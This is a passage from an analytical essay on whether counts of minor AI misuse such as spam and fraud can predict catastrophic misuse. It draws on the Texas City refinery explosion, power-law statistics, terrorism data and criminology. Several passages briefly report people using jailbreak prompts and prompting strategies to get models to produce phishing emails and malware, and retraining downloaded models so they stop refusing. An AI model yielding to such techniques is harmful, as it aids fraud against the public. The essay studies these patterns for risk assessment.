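Earlier startups of the tower had also shown signs of trouble. The Board examined computer records of 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one on the day of the explosion. The liquid rose above the range of the level instrument in 15 of the 19, or 14 of the 18 before the final startup. In eight of the 19, it stayed out of range for more than an hour. Twice between the beginning of 2003 and the explosion, the pressure also rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened and sent vapour to the blowdown drum.

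Operators overfilled the tower on purpose. They knew that a low level could damage the furnace and halt the startup, but nobody had taught them the danger of a high one. Following the written procedure would probably have prevented the explosion, as BP stressed afterward, but this is a poor explanation because operators had routinely departed from the procedure in earlier startups. Managers certified the procedure every year without correcting the problems that led operators to ignore it.

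Managers could have found all this in the refinery's computers, which held years of relevant data that BP never tallied. BP had a program for recording when equipment ran outside its operating limits, but nobody had set an upper limit for the level in this tower or switched on the feature that reported violations to managers.

### How strong a warning was it?

These events are *precursors*, minor events or near misses that have already completed part of the sequence leading to a particular kind of disaster. Some had completed more of it than others. A startup with ten feet of liquid in a 170-foot tower was far from an overflow. A cloud of flammable vapour near the ground needed only an ignition source to burn or explode, and could then kill anyone nearby.

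Neither kind of precursor shows that an explosion will happen on a particular day. Someone who had predicted an explosion every time the level went out of range would have been wrong 14 times before being right. Other plants may also have had similar events for decades without an explosion.

The warning holds whatever those odds are, because an engineer who sees flammable vapour escape from an open stack can explain how it might kill people, even if it never has. Amoco's safety standards required it to replace such systems during major modifications, yet in 1997 it installed a similar drum and stack. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, which burns escaping vapour in a controlled way, but the company chose a cheaper option.

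The prevention claim is reasonable when small and large releases escape by the same route, as they did at Texas City. A properly designed flare system, with a vessel large enough to catch the liquid, would have stopped the small releases and could have stopped the large one. Preventing falls would not have stopped releases by that route.

There were similar warnings at other refineries. In July 1994, workers at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a distillation tower for several hours while its outlet was shut and its instruments gave false readings. This caused a fire and explosion, and Britain's safety regulator sent the lessons to the industry, including BP. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, a tower overfilled during a startup at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. These cases fit Bellamy's finding about events within the same category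 of hazard.

### The wrong small events

The Baker Panel concluded that falling injury rates had given BP false confidence that process safety at its five US refineries was acceptable. It found that the rates did not predict process safety at those sites. Five refineries are too few to establish a general correlation, but the panel's point is mainly about causes, and the details of the explosion support it.

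Small events did warn of the Texas City disaster, but BP focused on the wrong ones. It counted injuries and paid people to reduce them, recorded leaks without acting on them effectively, and did not count overfilled towers at all. The equivalent mistake with AI misuse would be to treat a fall in spam or ordinary fraud as evidence of safety from a biological attack without first showing that the same failures could lead to both.

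The U.S. Chemical Safety Board writes in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) that companies at the time typically relied on personal-safety indicators, as BP did, and that the industry published a standard set of process-safety indicators in April 2010.

That same month, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The Board later compared the two disasters and found that BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had again paid close attention to personal injuries but too little to the hazards that could destroy the rig.

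## Can the risk of rare disasters be calculated from counts of small harms?

Counts of small harms can support a rough estimate of the risk of disaster, but only for disasters that arise in the same way as the small harms. Nobody knows how much of the risk of catastrophic AI misuse comes from disasters with a separate origin. Seismologists and insurers routinely use well-developed statistical methods to estimate the odds of events larger than almost any on record. Whether these methods work for AI depends on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the counts alone.

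### Two sources of disaster

A simple model separates disasters that grow out of minor events from those that do not:

major rate = p × minor rate + m

Here p is the chance that a minor event becomes a major one, and m is the yearly rate of disasters that do not grow out of minor events. The same disaster can fall under either term, depending on which minor events people count. At Texas City, the risk of an explosion fell mostly under p if someone counted vapour releases, but almost entirely under m if they counted falls and cuts.

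Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 minor events a year, p is one in a million, and m is 0.04 disasters a year. The minor events contribute 0.01 disasters a year, and the total is 0.05, or one disaster every 20 years on average. Halving the minor events lowers the total to 0.045, a reduction of only a tenth. Even eliminating them would leave 0.04. If m were zero, halving the minor events would halve the risk.

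The prevention claim therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from m, which is very hard to measure. In the invented case, an analyst comparing years with 10,000 minor events to years with 5,000 would need about 15,000 years of each to distinguish the difference in disasters from chance. The mining researchers could compare thousands of mines, but AI researchers have only one world in which to count catastrophes.

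The value of p can also change. A filter that stops clumsy fraudsters but misses skilled criminals reduces the number of minor events, but the remaining events are more dangerous on average. A more capable AI system could raise p or m even if the number of minor events stayed the same.

### Four years without a catastrophe

No case of catastrophic misuse is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence about the total rate. Chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, so the record covers about four years. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.75. By the usual 95% standard, four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, or three every four years.

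Much lower rates would still be alarming, and four years without a disaster are too few to distinguish between them. At the invented rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of four such years is 82%. With m set to zero, the rate would be 0.01 and the chance 96%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.05 would take 60 years without a disaster.

Even this weak upper limit assumes a constant rate. If only the newest AI systems could help much with a catastrophe, the years before their release are poor evidence of safety. With one relevant year instead of four, the upper limit rises to three catastrophes a year.

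### How quickly do events become rarer as they grow?

Instead of waiting for disasters, researchers can study how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For many kinds of harm, a *power law* describes this well:

P(X > x) = (x/x0)^(−a)

The left side is the chance that an event exceeds size x, given that it exceeds x0, the smallest size to which the law applies. Each tenfold increase in x divides this chance by 10^a. A small exponent a produces a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large events make up much of the total.

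Suppose an insurer has records of 10,000 frauds that each cost more than $10,000 and wants to know how many frauds above $1 billion to expect among them. A billion dollars is 100,000 times the threshold, so if losses follow a power law with tail exponent a, the expected number is 10,000 × 100,000^(−a).

| Exponent a | Drop in frequency per tenfold increase in size | Expected number above $1 billion |
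|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 0.0003 |

The same 10,000 frauds can thus imply three losses of a billion dollars or practically none. Estimates of a for real losses span much of this range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites values of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites a value of 1 for detected fraud by company managers. When a is 1 or less, the average loss is mathematically infinite. In practice, the average of past losses never stabilizes, because the next large loss can outweigh all the earlier ones.

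Estimates of a from small samples are very uncertain, because the standard estimate has an error of roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events and an estimate of 1, the plausible range for a is about 0.6 to 1.4, which would put the expected number of billion-dollar frauds anywhere from 10 to 0.001. With all 10,000 events, the range for a is 0.98 to 1.02, and the expected number is between 0.08 and 0.13. But these narrower ranges are valid only if the same power law holds from $10,000 to $1 billion, and thousands of frauds near $10,000 are little evidence of what happens near $1 billion.

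Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tested whether a single power law describes both small and large cyber losses. They started with 24 events over 30 years that each cost at least $1 billion, then added smaller events from insurance claims made from 2020 to 2024. Both sets fitted the same power law, in which events become five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size (an exponent a of about 0.7 to 0.85). They expect an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020 to 2024 about once in 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

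The figure of 206 years is more precise than the method allows. The range of five to seven alone means that an event 100 times larger could be 25 to 49 times rarer. Henderson and colleagues also had to estimate losses from the number of victims. Still, this is decent support for extrapolating to very large cyber losses from moderate ones, though not from spam, because an email that fools nobody does not lead to an insurance claim.

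### Terrorist attacks

The best case for extrapolation comes from terrorism, where the harm is intentional, as it is in AI misuse. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether smaller attacks could have indicated that one as deadly as 11 September 2001 was likely. Their database covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The second deadliest, after 9/11, was a set of truck bombings that killed about 500 people in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007.

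They removed 9/11 from the data and repeatedly drew random samples from the remaining attacks. For each sample, they fitted a curve to the larger attacks and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more, the reported toll in New York. They did this with a power law and with two other curves that fitted the data about equally well. They also made forecasts for 2012–2021, assuming different numbers of deadly attacks per year.

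| Curve | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | Forecast with 400 attacks a year | With 2,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When Clauset and Woodard also estimated from the data where the power law began, the historical chance of an attack at least as deadly as 9/11 rose to 35%. They concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, even though it killed more than five times as many people as any other attack in the data.

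The two researchers also found that the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. So although each attacker decides how much harm to attempt, the ratio of large to small attacks can be stable across thousands of attackers. Intent alone is therefore not enough reason to reject extrapolation for AI misuse. In their 2013 *Rejoinder* to critics, the researchers admit that this regularity is puzzling, given how much an event like 9/11 depended on particular circumstances.

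Including the smallest attacks made the estimate worse, which weakens the study's support for the accident pyramid. Clauset and Woodard fitted their main curves only to attacks that killed at least ten people, which were 994 of the 13,274. When they instead fitted a simple power law to every deadly attack, it predicted that 4.0% would kill ten or more, but 7.5% did. It also put the chance of a 9/11-sized attack at 18%, compared with 32% when the same calculation used only the larger attacks. An analyst of AI misuse would likewise have to find the size at which events begin to resemble catastrophes, and might have to discard most of the data.

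The results also vary with the data. A second database gave a 53% chance, with a plausible range of 12% to 85%. International attacks alone gave 48%, higher than the 35% for all attacks. These two figures cannot both be exactly right, because the full set includes the international attacks and so its chance must be at least as high. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), statisticians who commented on the study questioned its choice of curves and its assumption that attacks are independent.

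The forecasts also have a more basic limitation, which is that they assume the prevention claim. Clauset and Woodard draw every attack from the same distribution, so the expected number of catastrophic attacks is proportional to the number of attacks. In the two-source model, this sets m to zero and holds p constant. A ceasefire that ended most roadside bombings in Iraq would sharply reduce the forecast, even if a group elsewhere was still planning another 9/11.

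Data on past biological attacks are especially sparse. Clauset and Woodard analysed each weapon separately and estimated a 2.3% chance that a chemical or biological attack would have killed as many people as 9/11 over the 40 years studied, compared with 37% for explosives. The estimate is low because chemical and biological attacks of every size were rare. They urge strong caution in applying these figures to the future, because doing so assumes that each weapon will remain as common as it was. That assumption would no longer hold if AI made biological weapons easier to obtain.

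### Dragon kings

Some disasters are much larger than any extrapolation from smaller events would suggest. Didier Sornette, who studies extreme events at ETH Zurich, calls them "dragon kings". In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he defines them as events that differ from smaller events of the same kind in mechanism as well as size. The mechanism is often a feedback in which growth causes more growth.

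His clearest example is a breaking material. As a composite material weakens under constant stress, tiny cracks form inside it and give off sounds that researchers can record. The energies of these sounds follow a power law. Then one crack grows uncontrollably and the sample snaps, releasing many times more energy than the largest earlier crack. Extrapolating from the small cracks would have badly underestimated the energy of the final break.

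Financial crashes show how treating linked events as independent can cause the error. Sornette notes that the Nasdaq stock index fell by 10% in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If days were independent, three such days in a row should happen about once in four million years. Yet markets have had many crashes of that size within a few decades, because a large fall makes another more likely.

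Nuclear accidents are a more disputable example. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) studied 174 accidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage. It happened even though the number of costly accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) points out that a power law with a ≈ 0.4 could also produce one accident with 60% of the damage. The paper still classifies the largest accidents as dragon kings, based on further statistical tests and evidence that radiation releases can escalate uncontrollably once they pass a threshold.

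Statistics alone will often fail to settle whether an extreme event has a different mechanism from smaller ones, because there are so few extreme events. The terrorism study showed that 9/11 could be explained without a separate mechanism, but it could not rule one out. Knowing how the harm happens is more useful. A contagious pathogen has an obvious feedback loop, since each infected person can infect others, and self-copying malware has a similar one, but an ordinary fraudulent email does not.

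Which view is correct also affects what kind of warning is possible. If a catastrophe is just an unusually large member of a power law, counts may help estimate how often it will happen, but nothing distinguishes its early stages from those of a small event. If it is a dragon king, counts will underestimate the risk, but its mechanism may produce recognisable precursors. Sornette's *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese stocks. These cases are encouraging, but judging the method also requires knowing how many of its warnings were false.

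### Forecasts from AI incident counts

Researchers have begun to make projections for AI incidents too, though mostly of their number rather than their size. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) used counts from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor recorded about 20 a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. They projected the counts to 2030 by exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight than older ones.

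In the worst-case scenario, with unchecked AI adoption, incidents exceed 2,500 a month by 2030. They reach about 1,000 in the middle case and fall below the current level in the best case, which has strong regulation. The scenarios assume how well regulation will work, so they are not evidence that it does. They also cover all AI incidents, including accidents. In the two-source model, they forecast the minor rate but do not estimate p or m.

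Such a trend can change suddenly. In the same study, Cebrian and colleagues also examined more than 1,400 "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around an AI system's refusals, from December 2022 to December 2023. The number rose until OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023 and then fell, so a forecast made in May by extending the trend would have been wrong within weeks.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared incidents with use, much as the mining researchers adjusted injuries for hours worked. Their incident index combines public reports, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the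 two years.

That decline suggests that a typical use of AI has become safer, but it doesn't mean total risk fell. The incident index still nearly quadrupled in two years, and catastrophic risk should be measured in disasters per year, not per message. Trout and colleagues also warn that they have only three yearly data points and that their index mixes actual harm, prevented misuse and legal claims. The result held when they left out almost any one or two data sources, but removing a source cannot correct a bias that the others share.

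Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Lawsuits over deaths have followed. These examples involve AI errors more than deliberate misuse, and they were chosen as illustrations rather than a statistical sample.

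More draws from the same power law tend to produce a larger maximum, so record losses can grow without the tail becoming heavier. If a stays at 0.7 and the number of incidents rises 3.8-fold, the largest loss should typically be about seven times larger. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger, but hand-picked cases can't show how much of it comes from a change in the distribution.

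Self-driving vehicle incidents show how little data there may be on more serious harms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of incidents had levelled off while a severity-weighted total rose slightly. The rise was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p-value 0.078). Only three incidents counted as "substantial", and 96% were negligible or minor.

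### Counts also measure detection

A rising count of AI incidents, like a rising count of near misses, may reflect better reporting rather than more harm. According to Trout and colleagues, AI companies that invest more in finding misuse also find more of it, so better detection can make a company look worse.

A single administrative decision can change a count even more. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable, and took down the existing links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded them, but an analyst who left them in would have seen a surge in 2024 followed by an apparent improvement.

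News databases have their own distortions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an incident can appear as a new incident. Cebrian and colleagues' projections to 2030 extend the monitor's incident counts. Press attention is also heavy-tailed. *RiskNet* (2026) matched about 265,000 news reports to individual incidents and found that a small number of incidents attracted a large share of the coverage.

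A power-law estimate can also be distorted if people are more likely to report large losses than small ones. Suppose the true a is 1, but the chance that a loss is recorded doubles with each tenfold increase in size, until every loss above $1 million is recorded. The recorded losses below $1 million will then appear to have an a of about 0.7. Someone who extrapolates from them will overestimate the number of billion-dollar losses eightfold, even if every report is true.

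### Disasters without smaller versions

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) considers the opposite extreme from the terrorism forecasts. In its model, some property of an AI system or its surroundings varies at random. The loss is zero or small until that property crosses a critical threshold, when the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be enormous. Small losses need not occur before the jump, so counting them would not show how close the threshold was, and nearly all the risk would be in m.

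Perrier suggests that the property might be computing power, a system's degree of agency or the strength of attacks on it, but he has no data showing that any of these has such a threshold. He also equates the chance of an extreme loss with the chance of crossing the threshold, which is correct only if losses become extreme immediately beyond it. In his worked example, the jump in losses starts near zero and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so crossing by a little would cause little harm. The model shows that a harmless record is compatible with a large risk, but it gives no reason to think that AI misuse behaves this way.

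Estimating m therefore requires evidence other than incident counts. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened, and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. US terrorism insurers already do something similar. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

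The approach avoids assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible, an error that Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. But the probabilities would still come from expert judgement, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. A scenario is easier to judge when it specifies who would carry out the attack, what help they would need from AI and which safeguards would have to fail. Investigators can then compare those details with known cases of minor misuse.

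## Do spam and fraud share causes with catastrophic misuse?

Spam and fraud share some causes with catastrophic misuse, mainly weaknesses in how AI companies notice and stop harmful users. They have more in common with major cyberattacks, which often begin by deceiving someone, than with biological attacks, which also require materials and laboratory skill.

### Four kinds of misuse compared

The entries below describe typical cases in which the offender uses a model that a company runs on its own servers.

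| | AI-written spam | AI-assisted fraud | Large cyberattack | Biological attack | What is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender's aim | Sales or clicks | Money from particular victims | Extortion, sabotage or advantage over a rival state | Mass death or terror | Money, in the first two and some cyberattacks |
| AI capability needed | Fluent text | Convincing text, voices or images | Finding and exploiting weaknesses over many steps | Expert scientific help | Persuasive writing, in the first three |
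| Safeguards that must fail | Account limits; email filters | Refusals; bank checks; the victim's suspicion | Cyber classifiers; the target's own security | Biology classifiers; controls on materials | The AI company's account bans and monitoring, in all four |
| Inputs AI cannot supply | Ways to send mail in bulk | Bank accounts to receive the money | Computing equipment and money; sometimes an insider | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill | Money and false identities, in several |
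| What limits the damage | Most people ignore it | The victim's savings; frozen payments | Backups, separated networks and repair crews | Detection, treatment and how far the disease spreads | Very little |

Only the AI company's own controls appear in all four cases. Most of the other overlaps are among spam, fraud and cyberattacks, so evidence about fraud may help in judging cyber risk but be nearly useless for judging biological risk.

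Fraud can lead directly to a large cyberattack. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), one expert described a criminal using AI to manipulate somebody with privileged access to a hospital, power grid or water system. The deception might look just like an ordinary scam. The damage would depend on what the victim had access to, much as the damage from a falling object depends on who is standing below. This is the closest that deliberate misuse comes to the accidents in Heinrich's files. Fraud has no similarly direct route to creating a pathogen.

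### The case for common causes

The most obvious common cause is the general-purpose model. The same model can write an advertisement, imitate a bank, debug a program and explain a biology paper. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures applied to the model, such as filtering requests and checking outputs, can in principle reduce many risks at once. They consider their survey consistent with this view, but it adds little support because they did not ask the experts which measures work.

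A more specific link is that both kinds of misuse can exploit the same weaknesses in account controls and monitoring. If a fraudster banned by an AI company keeps returning under new names, somebody seeking help with a weapon could do the same. Even if the fraud losses are trivial, the repeated returns would expose a weakness that matters for every kind of misuse. A company with too few investigators may also miss both the fraudster and the more dangerous customer.

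Company priorities could weaken all these controls together. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI developer that spends time on safety takes on a competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A company under that pressure might launch a product before its abuse team was ready and cut short its tests of whether the product gives help with weapons. Budget cuts were a similarly broad common cause at Texas City, where they affected maintenance and training across the refinery.

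Developers lose control of models that anyone can download. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer can't see what they ask or cut off their access. Users can also retrain many of these models to stop refusing requests. These controls are missing whether someone uses the model for fraud or for anything else. But an uncontrolled model adds little to the risk of catastrophe if it isn't capable of helping with a difficult attack.

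Offenders can also share tools without meeting. Another survey comment, which Saeri and colleagues print under both fraud and cyberattacks, describes criminals building AI into toolkits and selling them as services. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that hackers use dozens of prompting strategies to get several companies' models to write phishing emails, scam websites and malicious software. A trick developed for fraud could therefore reach a buyer with much worse aims. This seems to me the best argument for taking minor misuse seriously, because it holds even if no fraudster becomes a terrorist. However, the trick would also have to work against the safeguards on more dangerous subjects, which may be different.

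### The case against

AI companies don't guard every subject equally. Hoffmann explains that a model usually lacks the context to recognise malicious intent, so a safeguard that stops it from writing phishing emails will probably stop it from writing ordinary emails too. She calls this the misuse-use tradeoff. A company that wants a useful product will therefore tolerate some fraudulent emails.

The tradeoff is different for requests that few legitimate customers make. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These were not meant to stop spam, so a spam email written by the model would not have shown that they had failed. A company's protections against biological misuse can be strong or weak regardless of how much spam it stops.

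BP likewise managed the risk of falls well but the risk of explosions badly. Blaming both kinds of accident on "poor safety management" is too general an explanation to show what needed fixing, and blaming spam, fraud and catastrophic misuse on "poor AI safeguards" can be just as vague.

Spam and fraud also require different capabilities from catastrophic misuse. Hoffmann found that the harm recorded so far is only weakly related to how capable an AI system is, and many of her examples involve simple systems built for a single task. This is good evidence that a weak system can do harm, but not that it can help cause a catastrophe, since none of her examples is a catastrophic attack. A model could write a million scam messages without being able to improve anyone's chance of completing a biological attack. If a later model gained that ability, the number of scam messages need not change.

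Finally, many of the barriers to catastrophic misuse are outside the AI company. A spam message can reach its victim seconds after a model writes it, but a would-be biological attacker who gets an answer just as quickly still has to obtain materials and do practical work. A drop in spam would not change how well suppliers or governments control those steps.

These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the common-cause hypothesis. Minor misuse can reveal a weakness that matters for catastrophe when it defeats a control that a catastrophic attacker would also have to defeat, so an investigator has to find out which control failed. A case in which someone used a stolen identity to get around a ban may be informative, but one in which the model simply wrote a polite email for a person with bad intentions probably isn't.

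### Are the offenders the same people?

A well-known theory in criminology suggests that spam, fraud and catastrophic misuse might share a cause. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argue that most crime has one underlying cause, low self-control, which develops largely in childhood and changes little afterwards. People with little self-control take what is easy and immediately rewarding, and neglect the later consequences. On this theory, offenders are versatile, so the same person may steal, fight and commit fraud as opportunities arise, and is also more likely to drink heavily, smoke and have accidents.

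The evidence supports much of this for ordinary crime. For *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin followed the police records of 9,945 boys born in 1945. The 627 boys with five or more offences, about 6% of the group, accounted for roughly half of all offences. The type of a boy's last offence was little help in predicting the type of his next one.

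In *Specialization in Juvenile Court Careers* (1988), David Farrington, Howard Snyder and Terrence Finnegan examined the court records of nearly 70,000 American juveniles. They found that the juveniles often switched between types of offence, but had a small but real tendency to repeat the same type. Both studies concern young people and mostly offline crime. Online fraud may attract more specialists, because one person can sell stolen data while another writes the messages and a third moves the money.

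Low self-control also predicts crime reasonably well. In 2000, Travis Pratt and Francis Cullen combined the results of 21 studies and found that it had a correlation of somewhat more than 0.2 with crime and similar behaviour. That makes low self-control one of the better predictors in criminology, but it leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory predicts that offenders will move from spam to fraud to simple hacking more readily than from any of these to catastrophic misuse. They think offenders are versatile because most crimes are easy. The person they describe is impulsive and gives up on long tasks, so he is a poor candidate for months of careful work on a biological weapon. Versatility would support the accident pyramid more strongly if offenders moved freely between all crimes, because a large number of fraudsters would then mean a large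 number of potential attackers.

AI might weaken that reassurance. If a system could do most of the planning and keep a difficult project going, an attacker would need less patience, and a larger share of ordinary offenders might be capable of serious harm. A test of scientific knowledge alone could miss this kind of uplift. However, such help would not give an impulsive fraudster a reason to want mass casualties.

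Even if fraudsters are more likely than other people to attempt a catastrophic attack, that link might have little practical value as a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fraudster in a million would attempt such an attack, compared with one in ten million other people. Fraudsters would be ten times as likely to attempt one, but an investigator who treated every fraudster as a future attacker would still be wrong 999,999 times in a million.

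### Minor crimes on the way to terrorism

Research on terrorism offers a better reason to study minor crimes, because some terrorists commit them to prepare for attacks. For *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (2006), Brent Smith, Kelly Damphousse and Paxton Roberts used federal court records to establish when and where members of terrorist groups had met, stolen supplies, obtained weapons or built bombs before attacks and planned attacks in the United States.

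They found that terrorists often left evidence of these preparations close to home. About 44% of the terrorists they examined lived within 30 miles of their targets. Local police would therefore have had a chance to notice some of the plots, but how long they had depended on the group. Environmental extremists often prepared over days, and international terrorists over months.

Ahmed Ressam, for example, lived in Montreal before US customs officers caught him in December 1999 with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. He supported himself there by theft and dealt in false passports. These offences were minor compared with the plot, but the false documents also helped him travel, so they were part of the preparation, whereas an ordinary thief's crimes would not have led to anything worse.

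Such cases are easy to over-read because, like the warnings investigators find after an industrial accident, they were found by looking back from a known outcome. Smith and his co-authors started with terrorists and examined their earlier conduct, which can show how often terrorists had committed theft but not how often thieves become terrorists. Court records also over-represent groups that left enough evidence to prosecute, so the most discreet attackers may have committed fewer preparatory crimes than the study suggests.

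Minor crime is also not a necessary step toward terrorism. For *The Financing of Jihadi Terrorist Cells in Europe* (2015), Emilie Oftedal examined 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Europe and found that nearly 40% had raised some money through crime. Most had not, and many relied on wages or savings. A low rate of fraud would therefore give an agency little assurance that no such cells were active.

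Some minor crimes move a particular plan forward, while others show only that somebody is willing to break the law. A purchase under a false name might bring a biological attack closer if the buyer needed the item for it, but a fraudster's thousandth scam email does not. Preparatory crimes like that purchase are precursors in the same sense as the vapour releases at the Texas City refinery, although an attacker intends the later steps and the refinery's operators did not.

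### What happens when a safeguard works?

Misuse differs from accidents because an offender who finds one route to harm blocked may deliberately try others until one works. Workers sometimes get round safety measures too, for instance by removing a machine guard that slows them down, but they aren't trying to get hurt.

When a crime becomes harder to commit, an offender may choose a different victim, place, time or method, or switch to another crime. Criminologists call this *displacement*. After British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, fraud with stolen cards in shops fell while telephone and internet fraud rose. Online shopping was growing at the same time, so not all of the rise was displacement.

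Terrorists have adapted to security measures too. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings, but some other kinds of hostage-taking became more common. Anyone who counted only hijackings would have overestimated how much safer the public had become.

But displacement is often incomplete, and sometimes crime that a measure didn't target falls too. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the comparisons they could make. In 27%, crime also fell nearby or in other ways the measure hadn't targeted. Many offenders are opportunists who give up when the easy opportunity disappears.

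People misusing AI can adapt most easily by rewording a request, opening another account or switching models. The jailbreak prompts that Cebrian and colleagues studied became less common after OpenAI updated ChatGPT. People may have given up, or they may have moved to methods and places the researchers weren't watching, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Someone who switches to a downloaded model disappears from the original company's records, so the company's misuse figures improve whether or not the harm continues.

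This makes the prevention claim much weaker for misuse than for accidents. Blocking fraud probably discourages casual offenders most, since they have other things to do. A person determined to kill thousands is less likely to give up after a refusal. Minor events would then become less frequent, but the total risk would hardly change.

Blocking minor misuse could also help prevent catastrophe if it improved a control that both kinds of offender must defeat, perhaps the checks on returning customers. But before claiming success, a company would have to monitor other accounts and models, as well as the route it had closed, to see whether offenders had moved.

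### What the incident databases contain

Most of the public evidence on AI misuse comes from news reports, and fraud makes up a large part of it. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to Hoffmann. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's incidents by type of risk, attributes 35% of them all, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors.

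Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 (77%) fall under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". Those 329 make up about 27% of the whole database. The remaining 97 fall under two categories, one for cyberattacks and weapons and one for disinformation, surveillance and influence. Cyberattacks and weapons therefore account for at most 8% of all incidents, and probably much less.

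The fraud category includes plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual images as well as theft by deception. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a language model sorted the incidents, so some may be in the wrong category. But only a very large error would reverse the ranking.

Newer reports show the same emphasis. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 108 incidents added to the database between November 2025 and January 2026. The largest group was impersonation for profit, often through false investment offers. In the next roundup, which covers February to April, deepfake scams were still prominent, and there was also a distinct cluster of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence (AI Incident Database, 2026).

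Studies of AI incidents differ on whether misuse or malfunction dominates. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found AI failures, such as errors and biased outputs, in 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. Most of the 200 were unintentional. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving only systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and found that malicious use was a common cause. The difference makes sense because Hoffmann's sample includes older systems, such as facial recognition and risk scores, which can do harm without anybody misusing them.

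Her sample also exposes a problem for the common-cause argument. In 48 of the 200 incidents, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or used one built to do harm, such as an app for making fake nude images. Public reports often omit this detail. If the system was built to do harm, it had no safeguard to fail, so the incident doesn't show how well a general-purpose model would resist a request for help with a weapon.

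Hoffmann warns that the databases also depend on what journalists notice. A celebrity deepfake is made to be seen. But a company may quietly close the account of somebody who asked alarming questions about a pathogen, and that event might never enter a public database, even though it could be far more relevant to catastrophe.

### What the experts fear

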